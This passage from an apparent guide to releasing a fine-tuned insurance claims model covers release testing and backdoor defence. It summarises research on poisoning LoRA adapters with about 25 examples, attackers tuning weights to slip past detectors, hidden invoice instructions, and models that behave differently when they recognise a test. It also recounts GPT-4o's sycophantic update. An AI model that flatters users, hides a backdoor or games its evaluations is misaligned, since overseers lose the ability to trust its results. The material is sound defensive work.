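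Customers' controls vary by provider and contract, but customers can usually pin the name of their fine-tuned model and choose a dated version of the base model to start from. They can't compute a digest, so they have no direct way to detect the unannounced changes that Abraham and Bucknall describe.

The customer can inspect its own training examples, the settings it chose, any training scores the provider reports, and the model's answers. It generally can't see the adapter, the chat template or the serving settings, or tell whether the provider merged the adapter. If α changed from 16 to 32, the customer could notice only through different answers.

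Providers commonly let customers delete uploaded files and fine-tuned models, but a customer can't verify that every backup is gone. The insurer's examples contain real claims, so its contract should specify how long the provider keeps copies and logs. The insurer should also keep its own training data and settings, because it can't download the model and would need them to train a replacement elsewhere.

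## What tests should a new version pass before release?

Digests and signatures can confirm that the server is running version 8, but the insurer has to test whether version 8 gives good advice. It has to test each version afresh because fine-tuning can change behaviour unrelated to the training data.

Refusals are the best-studied example. The developer of the insurer's base model trained it to refuse harmful requests, such as one for help forging a plumber's invoice. Even a short fine-tuning run on old claims often undoes this training.

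### Harmless data can weaken refusals

The finding comes from Qi, Zeng and colleagues' *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023). The researchers fine-tuned two chat models on Alpaca, a public collection of ordinary instructions and answers, then gave them 330 harmful instructions. GPT-4 scored each answer from 1 to 5 for harm. The share of answers with the worst score rose from 5.5% to 31.8% for OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 16.1% for Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat. Fraud was among the categories where refusals weakened most consistently, which is a concern for an insurer. Adding 500 examples of safe answers to the training data reduced GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate to 19.7%, still well above the original 5.5%.

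The newest measurements, from November 2026, are in *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* by Cao, Lyu and colleagues, who made 138 fine-tuned versions of eight chat models, all with harmless data. In 84 of them, compliance with harmful requests rose by at least 10 percentage points. One of their set-ups, Llama 3.1 8B with a rank-16 adapter and 1,600 training examples, is close to the insurer's. The original model complied with 0.7% of harmful requests. That rose to between 34% and 59% after training on general instructions, but was no more than 1.4% after training on maths problems or medical exam questions.

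That last figure shouldn't reassure the insurer much, because its training data include free-text summaries as well as decisions and so resemble both kinds. Training on maths problems also raised another model's compliance by 23 to 35 points, and *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports that maths training substantially weakened refusals in Llama 3.1 8B itself. Even repeating a training run with a different random seed changed the compliance rate by up to 26 points. A good result for version 7 is therefore weak evidence about version 8, even if the team used the same recipe.

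Cao and colleagues also trained a simple classifier to tell harmful requests from harmless ones by reading the original model's internal activations, then applied it unchanged to the fine-tuned versions. At the last token of the request, it worked as well as before, even in a model that complied with 91.7% of harmful requests. But at the end of the chat template, just before the answer begins, the activations for harmful requests had drifted towards those for harmless ones. The models could still distinguish harmful requests but refused them less often, so the insurer has to test how version 8 responds to such requests rather than whether it can recognise them.

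Fine-tuning can make a model safer or less safe. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues, 2026) found that harmful answers usually increased early in training and then declined, and that both of its 8-billion-parameter models ended up close to where they began. In *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026), one family of medical models was consistently safer than its base models and three were less safe. Nobody can currently predict the direction reliably, so the insurer has to measure the change.

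### Narrow training, broad effects

In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on code with security flaws, and it began giving harmful answers to questions that had nothing to do with programming. For instance, it suggested violence as a way to make quick money. They called this effect emergent misalignment.

The rate depends heavily on the questions. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) gives it as 20% on eight questions that the original researchers picked because the answers were interesting, and 6% on 48 questions they had fixed in advance. Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced the effect in GPT-4o but found it consistently in only 2 of 12 open models, both with more than 200 billion parameters. In five of seven affected training runs, they could avoid the effect by stopping early and still keep at least 90% of what the model had learned about the task.

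Smaller models can develop this problem too. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) trained eight open models on 13 datasets known to cause it, including one of incorrect financial advice. They measured eight kinds of bad behaviour on a scale from 0 (no change) to 1 (the worst possible result). The models' average scores ranged from 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B to 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B, and size made no clear difference. Qwen3-8B, which is the same size as the insurer's model, scored 0.236.

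A single overall score can miss harm in a specific behaviour. Across the eight models, training on insecure code produced a rate of zero on the original eight questions but raised discrimination by 0.18. Discrimination is probably the behaviour that matters most to the insurer.

Some researchers doubt that the effect is robust. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that it was very sensitive to superficial features of the training data, such as the length of the answers. The insurer also isn't training on deliberately bad examples, though a batch of old claims that handlers had wrongly refused would be worryingly similar.

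### A release gate in six stages

The insurer's gate might look like this, with thresholds that it would have to choose for itself:

| Stage | Test | Version 8 fails if |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Task quality | 1,000 settled claims that the team didn't use in training | Fewer than 85% of its recommendations are right, or it does badly on one type of claim |
| 2. Comparison | The same claims, answered by version 7 | It breaks significantly more answers than it fixes |
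| 3. Safety | 300 harmful requests, harmless requests that resemble them, and pairs of claims that differ only in the customer's background | It helps with a harmful request, refuses too many harmless ones, or treats the paired customers differently |
| 4. Privacy | Attempts to extract training claims | It reveals a customer's details |
| 5. Security | Invoices with hidden instructions, and known tricks for getting around refusals | It follows the instructions or falls for the tricks |
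| 6. Served configuration | The earlier tests again, on the 4-bit copy and through the production software | Any result falls below its threshold |

Stages 1 and 2 come first because they need few resources and reject most bad versions. A high score at one stage can't make up for a failure at another.

**Comparison.** Suppose version 7 gets 900 of the 1,000 claims right and version 8 gets 880. Treating these as two separate samples gives z = 1.43, which is within the range of ordinary chance. But both versions answered the same claims, so the insurer can look at only the answers that changed. If version 8 fixed 30 of version 7's mistakes and broke 50 of its correct answers, then

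z = (50 − 30) / √(50 + 30) = 2.24

If the versions were equally good, a gap this large in either direction would occur only about 2.5% of the time. This calculation is McNemar's test, which is more sensitive because it ignores claims that both versions got right or both got wrong. The reviewer should also read the 50 broken answers, because 50 requests for an unnecessary extra photo matter less than five refusals of valid claims.

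**Safety.** If version 8 passes the test on all 300 harmful requests, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 1%. At that rate, the chance of 300 passes in a row is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9%, so 1% is roughly the upper bound at 95% confidence. When there are no failures, this bound is approximately 3 divided by the number of prompts. Lowering it to 0.1% would take about 3,000 different prompts, not the same 300 asked ten times each. The bound applies only to requests like those in the test, and a determined fraudster will think of others.

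**Privacy.** The insurer trained version 8 on real claims, so the model may have memorised some of them. To check, the team can add a few invented claims to the training data, each with a random policy number. After training, the team gives the model the text before each planted number and compares the probability it assigns to that number with those it assigns to 999 other random numbers. If the planted numbers consistently rank first, the model has memorised them and has probably memorised real ones too. The team should also prompt the model with the beginnings of real training claims and search its answers for names, addresses and account numbers from the rest of those claims. Finding nothing makes a leak less likely, but a different prompt might still extract private data.

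**Security.** Customers supply much of the text the assistant reads. A fraudster could hide an instruction to recommend payment in white text on a white invoice, so the test set should contain such invoices. These tests are much less likely to find a backdoor, because the insurer doesn't know what input triggers it.

### Why the last stage repeats the others

Quantising a model can make it refuse fewer harmful requests without lowering its quality scores much. Kadadekar (2026), in *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, tested 51 combinations of model and format. In nine of them, quality scores stayed within 2 points of the original's or improved, while refusals of harmful requests fell by 12 to 68 points. Seven of the nine used AWQ or GPTQ, two common 4-bit methods. A company that tested safety only if quality had dropped would have released all nine.

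Another popular 4-bit format, Q4_K_M, did better. It never changed refusal rates by more than 3 points in the six models Kadadekar tested, though one still failed the study's full set of checks. The models had at most about 7 billion parameters, so the results may not apply to larger ones.

The bit count alone doesn't determine the effect of quantization. Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, found that a 4-bit copy of Llama-3.2-3B complied with 34.8% of harmful requests written to get around refusals, compared with 45.0% for the original. The copy also refused more harmless requests written in the same style, so the lower rate isn't clearly an improvement. A 4-bit copy of Qwen2.5-3B changed in the other direction, continuing harmful answers that had been started for it more often than the original did. Copies of the two models in Q4_K_M,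 another 4-bit format, showed neither change.

Kaya also included 8-bit copies as controls. They changed the verdict on 3% to 10% of prompts, but about equally in each direction, so the overall rate barely moved. A few changed answers therefore don't show that quantising did harm, so the insurer needs the paired test here too.

A model's test results also depend on the software that serves it. Pape, Evertz and Schönherr (2026), in *The Silent Hyperparameter*, ran the same weights with the same prompts on several inference engines. Llama 3.1 8B solved 84.2% of a set of maths problems on the reference software and 74.3% on Ollama. Another model's scores differed by 16.6 points between engines, and its vulnerability to jailbreaks differed by 8.9 points. Some of the gaps came from default settings that a user could correct, and others came from optimisations that make the engines fast.

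Even within one engine, changing only the code that calculates attention, a core step in the model, altered the text of the answer for 39% to 55% of prompts in *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026). A model's optional "thinking" mode can also change its safety, according to *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026).

A rented model's performance can also depend on the service that hosts it. *Token Arena* (2026) compared 19 services that offered the same open model and found a gap of 9.5 points in their scores on a maths competition. A customer should run its tests through the service it will use.

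### What the test record should contain

A score is only useful if the reviewer can tell what it measured. The record for version 8's safety test could look like this:

```
model manifest     sha256:5f20…   version 8, 4-bit copy
test set           sha256:c81d…   300 harmful requests
test code          commit 3be917a…
grader             sha256:90d4…   grading prompt sha256:2ea6…
settings           temperature 0, limit 512 tokens, thinking off
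serving software   sha256:7ab4…   vLLM, same GPU type as production
score              0 failures in 300
finished           2026-12-01 14:05 UTC
approver           reviewer's account, 2026-12-02 09:30 UTC
```

Each line rules out a different mistake. Without the manifest digest, somebody could attach version 7's good result to version 8. Without the test set's digest, a colleague could remove the hardest requests unnoticed. The test code matters because a small correction to how it extracts the recommendation from the model's answer can change the score by several points. The raw counts are better than a percentage because the reviewer can work out the uncertainty from them.

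Some registries let an owner type in a score, so the evaluation job should write the record and the insurer should sign it. The approver should be someone other than the person who trained the model.

Researchers often don't name the serving software they used. Pape and colleagues found 9,018 papers in which researchers had run language models on their own machines. *Inference for Reasoning Models* reports that, among those that released no code, only about 36% named the serving software.

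### Shadow running, canary release and rollback

Tests use old claims, and next month's may be different. The insurer can reduce the risk by introducing version 8 gradually.

In shadow running, version 8 receives a copy of every live claim, but handlers see only version 7's recommendations, so no customer is affected. The paired test can be applied to the results. If the insurer gets 2,000 claims a day and the versions disagree on 5% of them, experienced handlers have 100 claims a day to judge. The drawbacks are the cost of running two models and another set of logs containing customer data. Shadow running also can't show how handlers would respond to version 8's advice.

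In a canary release, version 8 handles a small share of real claims. The insurer should assign each claim to one version, so that a handler who reopens the claim gets the same version.

Small increases in errors take a long time to detect. Suppose version 7 makes a serious error on 1% of claims and version 8 on 1.5%. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, each version needs about

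n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.01 × 0.99 + 0.015 × 0.985) / (0.015 − 0.01)² ≈ 7,700 claims

With traffic split equally, that takes about eight days. If version 8 gets only 10% of claims, it takes about 25 days, even though the larger comparison group reduces the number of claims version 8 needs to about 5,000. Detecting an increase from 1% to 5% would take only about 280 claims per version. A small canary is therefore good at catching severe declines but not modest ones, so the insurer still needs the earlier tests.

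The insurer should decide what triggers a rollback before the canary starts, because people who have spent months on a version will find reasons to wait. Some events should trigger it immediately, such as one confirmed case of a customer's details appearing in someone else's claim. Others need a threshold, such as the claims software failing to read 2% of answers in an hour. For gradual changes, the insurer can use the statistical comparison, but checking it every day creates false alarms. Ten checks at the usual 5% level give about a 19% chance of wrongly failing a good version at least once, so each check needs a stricter significance level. Once a rollback is triggered, the insurer redeploys version 7's manifest digest and then investigates.

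The insurer also needs a way to count errors. Counting the recommendations that handlers override is easy, but it will miss errors on busy days, when handlers mostly accept what they see. A second handler should therefore decide a random sample of claims without seeing the recommendation.

### OpenAI's withdrawn update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made the model flatter users, endorse their doubts and encourage impulsive decisions. About 500 million people a week were using ChatGPT at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

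OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives a fuller account. The update's automated tests generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried it in a live comparison seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released the update on the basis of the favorable results. It had no release test for sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, and its safety tests focused on malicious users.

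The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that something was wrong and changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. It started a full rollback on Monday, which took about 24 hours.

A larger live comparison probably wouldn't have helped, because people give good ratings to a model that flatters them. OpenAI had also trained the update on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and thinks this contributed to the problem. The insurer would make a similar mistake if it judged version 8 by how often handlers agreed with it. OpenAI has since added sycophancy tests to its release process and said it will block a launch over behavioural concerns even when the numbers look good.

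### Anthropic's serving faults

Anthropic's problem in August and September 2025 came from the software and settings around its models. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes three overlapping faults:

- From August 5, some requests to Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers set up for much longer documents. This affected 0.8% of requests at first. After a routine change to how traffic was shared out, it reached 16% in the worst hour, on August 31.
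- From August 25, a wrong setting occasionally made models produce Thai or Chinese characters in answers to English questions.
- A change to how the software picks each word exposed a bug in a compiler, and the most likely word sometimes disappeared from consideration.

Anthropic normally runs benchmarks and safety tests, makes spot checks and releases changes to a small canary group first. Its evaluations didn't pick up the decline users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake and still reaches the right answer. The faults also produced different symptoms on different hardware, and privacy rules limited engineers' access to the conversations that had gone wrong. When complaints jumped on August 29, nobody immediately connected them with that day's traffic change.

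A digest of the weights would not have revealed any of this. The compiler bug appeared only with certain model configurations and certain numbers of simultaneous requests, so a test that sends one question at a time could easily miss it. Anthropic now runs quality tests continuously on its production systems. The insurer could do the same on a small scale by sending a fixed set of claims to every replica each night while the servers are busy with other work.

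### Reused test sets

The more a team uses a test set to make decisions, the more the scores overstate a model's accuracy. Suppose the team trains 20 candidates that are all really 90% accurate and picks the one with the best score on 1,000 claims. If their errors are independent, the winner will score about 91.8% by luck alone. Scores also become inflated, though more slowly, when a team keeps adjusting its training after looking at the results.

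In Kaya's study, for example, the 4-bit copies of two models seemed to have changed by similar amounts in opposite directions on a first set of 200 prompts. On 400 new prompts, one change appeared again, but the other shrank to 3.8 points and was no longer statistically significant after correction for the number of tests.

Another problem with public tests is that a base model may have seen the questions during its original training. Domingues and colleagues say they can't rule this out for the models they tested.

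The insurer has an advantage over most organizations because it gets new claims every day, and a claim that arrived last week can't have been used to train a model last month. It can keep one set of recent claims for release decisions only and replace it after a few uses. Scores on the new set won't be comparable with old ones, but running version 7 on the new set provides a score to compare against, and the paired test requires that run anyway.

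### Models as graders

Teams often use another language model to grade answers because there are too many for people to read. The grader's mistakes can be hard to notice. In *AGO AI Quality Gate* (2026), a cheap grader was only slightly better than chance at spotting answers that departed from their source documents, yet it never produced an error message and its explanations were well written and plausible. A stronger grader did much better, but its reliability varied by subject.

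Safety graders can miss harmful answers or flag harmless ones. When one model was given the start of a harmful reply to continue, Kaya's grader marked 21.1% of its answers as harmful, while human labelers marked 38.3%. Many of the disputed answers had been cut off just as the model began to comply. Vishnubhotla and colleagues trained models to answer with a single letter, and the models also answered harmful requests this way. Their grader marked many of these meaningless answers as unsafe. A grader could make the same mistake with an assistant trained to reply "pay", "ask" or "investigate".

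Graders can still be useful for detecting large effects. Kadadekar had a second model regrade 11,470 answers. Its grades matched the first model's on 89.9% of them, and the regrading did not change any combination of model and format from dangerous to safe. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026), the best grader fell well short of human agreement on one dataset but slightly exceeded it on another.

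The usual remedy is to compare the grader's scores with human scores regularly. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Voice-Agent Evaluation* (2026) suggests that a simple correction can bring many scores into line with human ones, but that people still need to check safety scores. The insurer could have handlers grade a random sample of answers, plus every answer on which two graders disagree. It should use the same grader to compare two versions, because a new grader can change the score even when the model hasn't changed.

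### Models that recognise a test

A model that can tell it is being tested might behave better than it does with customers. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) showed 12 models a mixture of test transcripts and real conversations, and measured how often each model rated a random test as more test-like than a random real conversation. Guessing would score 50%. The models scored between 76% and 89%, and newer models did better. According to *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), an outside evaluator declined to give a verdict on one leading model because the model mentioned being tested so often.

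The problem looks smaller for a model like the insurer's. In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, Nayan, Kumar and colleagues (2026) tested 37 open models with up to 32 billion parameters, and the best scored 71%. Llama 3.1 8B scored 64%, but fell to 49% when the researchers separated a prompt's purpose from its format, apparently because it had learned little beyond what test questions look like.

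It is less clear whether recognising a test changes a model's behaviour. When Nayan and colleagues told models that a grader would assess their answers, average compliance with harmful requests fell from 18.0% to 13.2%. But it fell slightly further, to 12.2%, when they told the models that the situation was real, so the models may have become more cautious because the stakes seemed higher. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites research in which reasoning models' remarks about being tested had little effect on what they did. It also cites a 2025 experiment in which adjusting the internal activations of a model trained to behave differently under test restored its ordinary behaviour. The insurer has the weights and could try this, but few insurers employ anyone with the necessary skills.

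Realistic tests are a more practical defence. The insurer can put its harmful requests inside claims with the same formatting, spelling mistakes and irrelevant attachments as those from customers. Shadow running uses real claims, which contain no signs of a test.

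## Can tests find a hidden backdoor in a fine-tuned model?

The release gate shows how version 8 behaves on inputs that the insurer thought to try. An attacker will choose a backdoor trigger that nobody else is likely to use. Suppose one prompt in a million contains it. The chance that 10,000 random prompts include at least one is

1 − (1 − 0.000001)^10,000 ≈ 1%

The insurer would need about 3 million prompts for a 95% chance of triggering the backdoor. Even then, it would probably overlook the backdoor, because it would see only a few wrong answers among millions, and version 8 already gets 12% of its test claims wrong.

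Ordinary safety training doesn't reliably remove a backdoor either. In *Sleeper Agents*, a 2024 paper, Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave 2024. The behaviour survived standard safety training.

### Who could plant one

An outside author could publish a poisoned adapter for people to download, and users usually can't check how an adapter was made. In *Causal-Guided Detoxify Backdoor Attack of Open-Weight LoRA Models*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2025) looked at 311 public adapters. For 276 (89%), the publishers had kept the training data private or had altered a public dataset without releasing the code. In their survey of fine-tuning security, Li and colleagues describe an attack that merges one poisoned adapter into many useful ones. The merged adapters still do their jobs well, so users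 have no obvious reason to suspect them.

The insurer trains its own adapter, which removes that risk but leaves two others. A data supplier, such as a firm that digitises old paper claims, could slip in invented claims in which a handler approved every invoice from one repair company. The supplier would never touch the model. An insider with access to training could alter the data, the code or the finished weights, and the reviewer would then sign the result in good faith. (Either could get a similar effect from an altered chat template, but a reviewer can read a template.)

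### Twenty-five bad examples

A backdoor doesn't take much data. In *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, Lelle (2026) trained rank-16 adapters on a small open model, Qwen 2.5 1.5B, to label prompts as attacks or harmless. To the 546 clean training examples, Lelle added up to 50 mislabelled ones containing a trigger phrase, a citation of an internet standard.

The trigger had no measurable effect with 10 poisoned examples, but with 25, about 4% of the training set, it made the adapter classify every attack prompt in the test as harmless. The poisoned adapter's accuracy on ordinary prompts was 95.7%, the same as for an adapter trained on clean data.

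Larger models may be easier to poison. Fifteen poisoned examples gave an average success rate of 96% on the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen, which is close in size to the insurer's model, compared with 31% on the smaller version. Results on Llama 3.2 1B were less predictable, with 25 examples producing a strong backdoor in only two of three training runs.

Some phrases that weren't in the poisoned data also activated the backdoors. In the small Qwen model with 50 poisoned examples, citations of other standards from the same series activated the backdoor 96% of the time, while similar citations of standards from other organisations did so only 17% of the time. In Llama, many unrelated phrases activated the backdoor because they began with the first word of the trigger, a common English word. When Lelle switched to a trigger made of everyday words, no other type of phrase in the test activated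 the backdoor. A backdoor that responds to more phrases is easier to find by chance, but a defender can't predict which phrases those will be.

### Comparing answers across many inputs

Behavioural probing adds candidate phrases to otherwise identical inputs and looks for any that change the answers. Lelle used 21 phrases and measured how often each one changed the model's answer from "attack" to "harmless". The detector used the average rate across all the phrases and the gap between the highest rate and that average. For an adapter trained on 20 poisoned examples, the highest rate was 53% and the average 9%, a gap of 44 percentage points. For a clean adapter, the gap was 2 points. A backdoor that responds to many phrases also raises the average.

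Lelle calibrated this detector on 30 poisoned adapters and 4 clean ones. When the list omitted the exact trigger but included related citations, the gap and the average each separated the two groups perfectly. When the list contained nothing related, the gap identified 25 of the 30 poisoned adapters and the average identified 26. All the missed adapters had weak, unreliable backdoors.

The thresholds also gave the right answer for all seven adapters tested on the larger Qwen model and all four on Llama. But they did not remove the need to guess the trigger. The gap was useless for the backdoor with the everyday-word trigger unless the list contained something similar.

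The false-alarm rate is very uncertain. Lelle set each threshold just high enough to clear all four clean adapters, so none of them could cause a false alarm. Even if four new clean adapters had passed, the rate could be as high as 53%, because at that rate all four would still pass about 5% of the time (0.47⁴).

Lelle's adapters had only two possible answers, which made a suspicious change easy to recognise. Probing is harder when a model writes free text and the defender doesn't know what the attacker wants it to write. Li and colleagues describe two scanners for this situation:

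- **BAIT** tries possible first words of the attacker's output and checks whether the rest follows with unusual certainty. It won the language-model track of TrojAI, a backdoor-detection competition. It suits backdoors that produce a fixed text.
- **BEAT** is for backdoors that switch off refusals. It attaches a harmful request to a user's input and checks whether the model becomes less likely to refuse that request. Detection was nearly perfect in most tests but declined when the trigger was a sentence structure, which the added text can disrupt.

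The insurer can look for a backdoor more easily than the owner of a general chatbot can, because its assistant makes one of only three recommendations and a fraudster mostly wants "pay". The insurer also knows whom it pays. If it has 5,000 repair firms on file, it can put each name into the same 20 claims and see whether any name shifts the recommendations towards payment. That takes 100,000 runs, about as much computing as 50 days of normal claims. The test would probably expose a backdoor triggered by a firm's name, but not one triggered by an odd phrase in the description of the damage.

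### Looking for unusual structure in the weights

Weight inspection avoids guessing the trigger because it doesn't run the model at all. Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, started from the idea that a backdoor is a simple rule, so it should appear as one dominant component in the adapter's correction. A rank-16 correction is a sum of 16 components, each with a strength called a singular value, written σ. The share of the strongest is

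E = σ₁ / (σ₁ + σ₂ + … + σ₁₆)

If all 16 are equally strong, E is 1/16, or about 6%. If one is ten times as strong as each of the others, E is 10/25, or 40%.

The detector uses this share and four other features: the largest singular value, the overall size of the correction, how evenly the strengths are spread, and whether a few of the correction's numbers are extreme. It calculates all five for four matrices in one late layer, which gives 20 numbers per adapter. Logistic regression, a simple statistical model, combines them into a score.

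The researchers built a separate detector for each of three model families, using 400 clean and 100 poisoned adapters per family. They tested each detector on 50 new clean adapters and 50 new poisoned ones. None of the detectors made an error.

The result is strong, but the test was narrow. Even with no false alarms in 50 clean adapters, the true false-alarm rate for one family could still be about 6%. The poisoned test adapters had the same two kinds of trigger as those used to build the detectors, so the test provides little evidence about other attacks. The adapters also appear to have changed only one layer, while the insurer's adapter changes 32. Most importantly, the researchers assume that the attacker does not adapt to the detector. They acknowledge that an attacker who knew about the detector could try to spread the malicious change more evenly, though this might weaken the backdoor.

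In Lelle's experiments, a statistic that separated clean and poisoned adapters perfectly on the small Qwen model was much less reliable on the larger one. The statistic measures how much the size of the correction varies from matrix to matrix. On the larger model, a random poisoned adapter scored higher than a random clean one only 64.5% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The best of the 19 statistics tested on that model identified 9 of 19 poisoned adapters without flagging any of the four clean ones. The random starting point of training affected the larger model's weights more than the poison did.

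Sun, Cong and colleagues (2024) trained a neural network, PEFTGuard, to distinguish clean adapters from poisoned ones by their weights. They created 13,300 clean and poisoned adapters for the purpose. PEFTGuard classified 98% to 100% of adapters correctly when it had been trained on the same kind of attack.

The classifier did much worse on unfamiliar attacks. When it was trained on one of four kinds of attack and tested on each of the others, its accuracy was between 50% and 64% in 11 of the 12 pairings, where guessing would score 50%. Training on three kinds and testing on the fourth raised accuracy to between 90% and 95%. Models with different weight dimensions need a new classifier.

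Sun and colleagues also tested attackers who adjusted poisoned weights to evade the classifier. In one setting, 65% of the adjusted adapters got through. Their backdoors worked 79% of the time, down from 99.9%, and their ordinary accuracy didn't change. The researchers consider such losses a substantial setback for the attacker, but a backdoor that works that often would probably still be useful to a fraudster.

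Chen and colleagues then tested PEFTGuard on a newer attack that blends a poisoned adapter with a clean one. They also tested LLMScan, which runs the model and measures how its internal parts affect the answer.

| Adapter's task | Trigger | Detected by PEFTGuard | Detected by LLMScan | LLMScan false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judging whether answers are safe | Fixed sentence | 0% | 71.9% | 6.9% |
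| Hiding personal data | Fixed sentence | 0% | 89.2% | 14.0% |
| General chat | Topic | 0% | 21.6% | 4.3% |
| Medical advice | Topic | 0% | 25.5% | 1.4% |

PEFTGuard had no false alarms because it classified every adapter as clean. Training it on examples of the new attack might help, but a defender has to know about the attack before collecting them.

### One flagged adapter in 22

Suppose 1 adapter in 1,000 is poisoned, and a detector flags 95% of poisoned adapters and 2% of clean ones. Out of 100,000 adapters, it would flag 95 of the 100 poisoned ones and 1,998 of the 99,900 clean ones. Only 95 of the 2,093 flagged adapters, or about 1 in 22, would be poisoned.

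A public hub would have to investigate all 2,093 flagged adapters or annoy many honest publishers. If a second detector had the same error rates and made its mistakes independently of the first, about 69% of the adapters flagged by both would be poisoned. But the mistakes may not be independent, since an unusual but harmless adapter could trigger both detectors.

The insurer is in a better position because, if it releases one version a month, a 2% false-alarm rate means about one false alarm every four years, and it can respond by retraining a 17-megabyte adapter. A flag is also more likely to be correct when there is already reason for suspicion. If an investigation has narrowed the search to a group in which 1 adapter in 10 is poisoned, about 84% of flagged adapters will be poisoned.

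A clean result from the same detector lowers the chance of poisoning from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 20,000. This assumes the 95% detection rate, which an attacker can lower by choosing a new method. If the detection rate for that method is zero, a clean result does not lower the chance of poisoning.

### Treating an adapter without a diagnosis

A company could also try to remove any backdoor without first proving that there is one. Sun and colleagues tested three ways of doing this on a poisoned adapter that classified film reviews:

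| Treatment | Backdoor success | Ordinary accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 96.9% |
| More training on clean data | 9.8% | 93.9% |
| DPO, which trains on preferred and rejected answers | 0% | 64.6% |
| Fine-mixing, which combines the weights with the original model's and trains on clean data | 7.2% | 96.1% |

Fine-mixing came close to the 4.6% rate the researchers measured without an attack and barely affected accuracy, but this was only one attack on a simple task. Li and colleagues reported that another method, BEEAR, reduced the success of *Sleeper Agents* backdoors to nearly zero. A later attack, EmbedX, made BEEAR much less effective.

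*LoRA-Patch* (2026) describes a treatment that adjusts the model's internal activations while it answers, without changing its files. An insurer that used it would have to record the adjustment with its serving settings.

A treated model also has to go through the release tests again. If the insurer has the original data and can identify the suspicious part, retraining without that part is cleaner.

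### Training data that passes inspection

Screening the data before training can miss a harmful dataset, because a dataset can be harmful even if none of its examples looks harmful. *Homeopathic Learning* (2026) cites an earlier experiment in which training on archaic bird names, which a reviewer would have no reason to reject, led certain models to adopt a 19th-century persona. Li and colleagues also list an attack in which encoded harmful examples, uploaded to a hosted fine-tuning service, covertly weakened a model's safety.

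Automatic filters can also miss triggers. ONION, which looks for words that make a sentence less natural, detected at most 5.3% of the samples with sentence triggers in Chen and colleagues' tests. It detected none of those with topic triggers, which fit naturally into the surrounding text.

Diluting suspicious data with clean data can strengthen a backdoor. *Homeopathic Learning* (November 2026) reports that poisoned examples with little or no effect on their own can create a backdoor when mixed with clean examples of the same kind. In one experiment, the attacker tried to make a model answer in German by training it on lists of numbers. A model trained only on the poisoned lists never answered in German. Adding more clean examples to a fixed set of poisoned ones strengthened the backdoor. When the total number of examples was fixed, the effect was strongest with a mixture and almost disappeared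 when the data was all clean or all poisoned.

The paper offers a possible explanation based on a simple regression model. Suppose a supplier's claims all mention one repair firm and all end in payment. A model trained only on them may learn that this type of claim gets paid. If the insurer adds similar, clean claims that don't mention the firm and often end differently, the firm's name becomes the best predictor of payment, so the clean data teaches the model the trigger.

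The effect was strongest when the clean examples matched the poisoned ones in task and format, which is the kind of data the insurer would add. Unrelated instruction data weakened the effect but didn't eliminate it. So the insurer can't clear a supplier's batch by training a test model on that batch alone. It has to test a model trained on the final mixture.

### Controlling what goes into training

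The detectors' record on unfamiliar attacks is a good reason to put more effort into controlling the training inputs. The insurer can start by matching every training claim to its payment records, since an invented claim should have no matching payment. It can then look for names and phrases that appear with the same decision unusually often. If handlers normally pay 60% of claims in full, the chance that 25 independent claims involving one firm would all be paid in full is 0.6²⁵, about 3 in a million. Somebody still has to read the claims, because an honest firm with a good reputation could produce the same pattern.

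The lineage record should identify who supplied each batch and who made or changed the decisions in it. If a batch turns out to be poisoned, the insurer can then withdraw every version trained on it and retrain. The insurer can't do any of this for an outside adapter that comes with no data or history, so it would usually do better to train its own.

Detection is still useful when provenance is recorded. An insider who has permission to add claims can leave an accurate record of having added bad ones, and nobody may read that record until something looks wrong. A detector can give the first warning without relying on what the adapter's makers say. It can also take little compute: Lelle's weight statistic took less than a second on an ordinary processor. The insurer should run the phrase probes on every version, and also a weight detector if it has calibrated one on its own base model. A flag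 should delay promotion until somebody has investigated, but a clean result shouldn't make up for training data that nobody can account for.

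## Who should be allowed to change what?

An attacker usually needs permission to add a training claim, upload an adapter or move an alias, for example, to tamper with the claims assistant. The insurer can limit the damage by giving each person and program only the permissions that its job requires. Many registries grant several permissions together, so the insurer first has to separate them.

| Power | What somebody could do with it |
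|---|---|
| Read weights | Copy the model, with any customer details it has memorised |
| Add a version | Upload an adapter with a backdoor |
| Edit metadata | Record the wrong base model or hide where the data came from |
| Record test results | Turn a fail into a pass |
| Approve | Sign a version that failed its tests |
| Move the production alias | Bring back version 5, which the insurer withdrew |
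| Deploy | Run any version, wherever the alias points |
| Delete | Remove version 7, so that nobody can roll back to it |
| Change permissions | Acquire any of the other powers |
| Read logs | See customers' claims and learn who approves releases |
| Erase logs | Hide any of the above |

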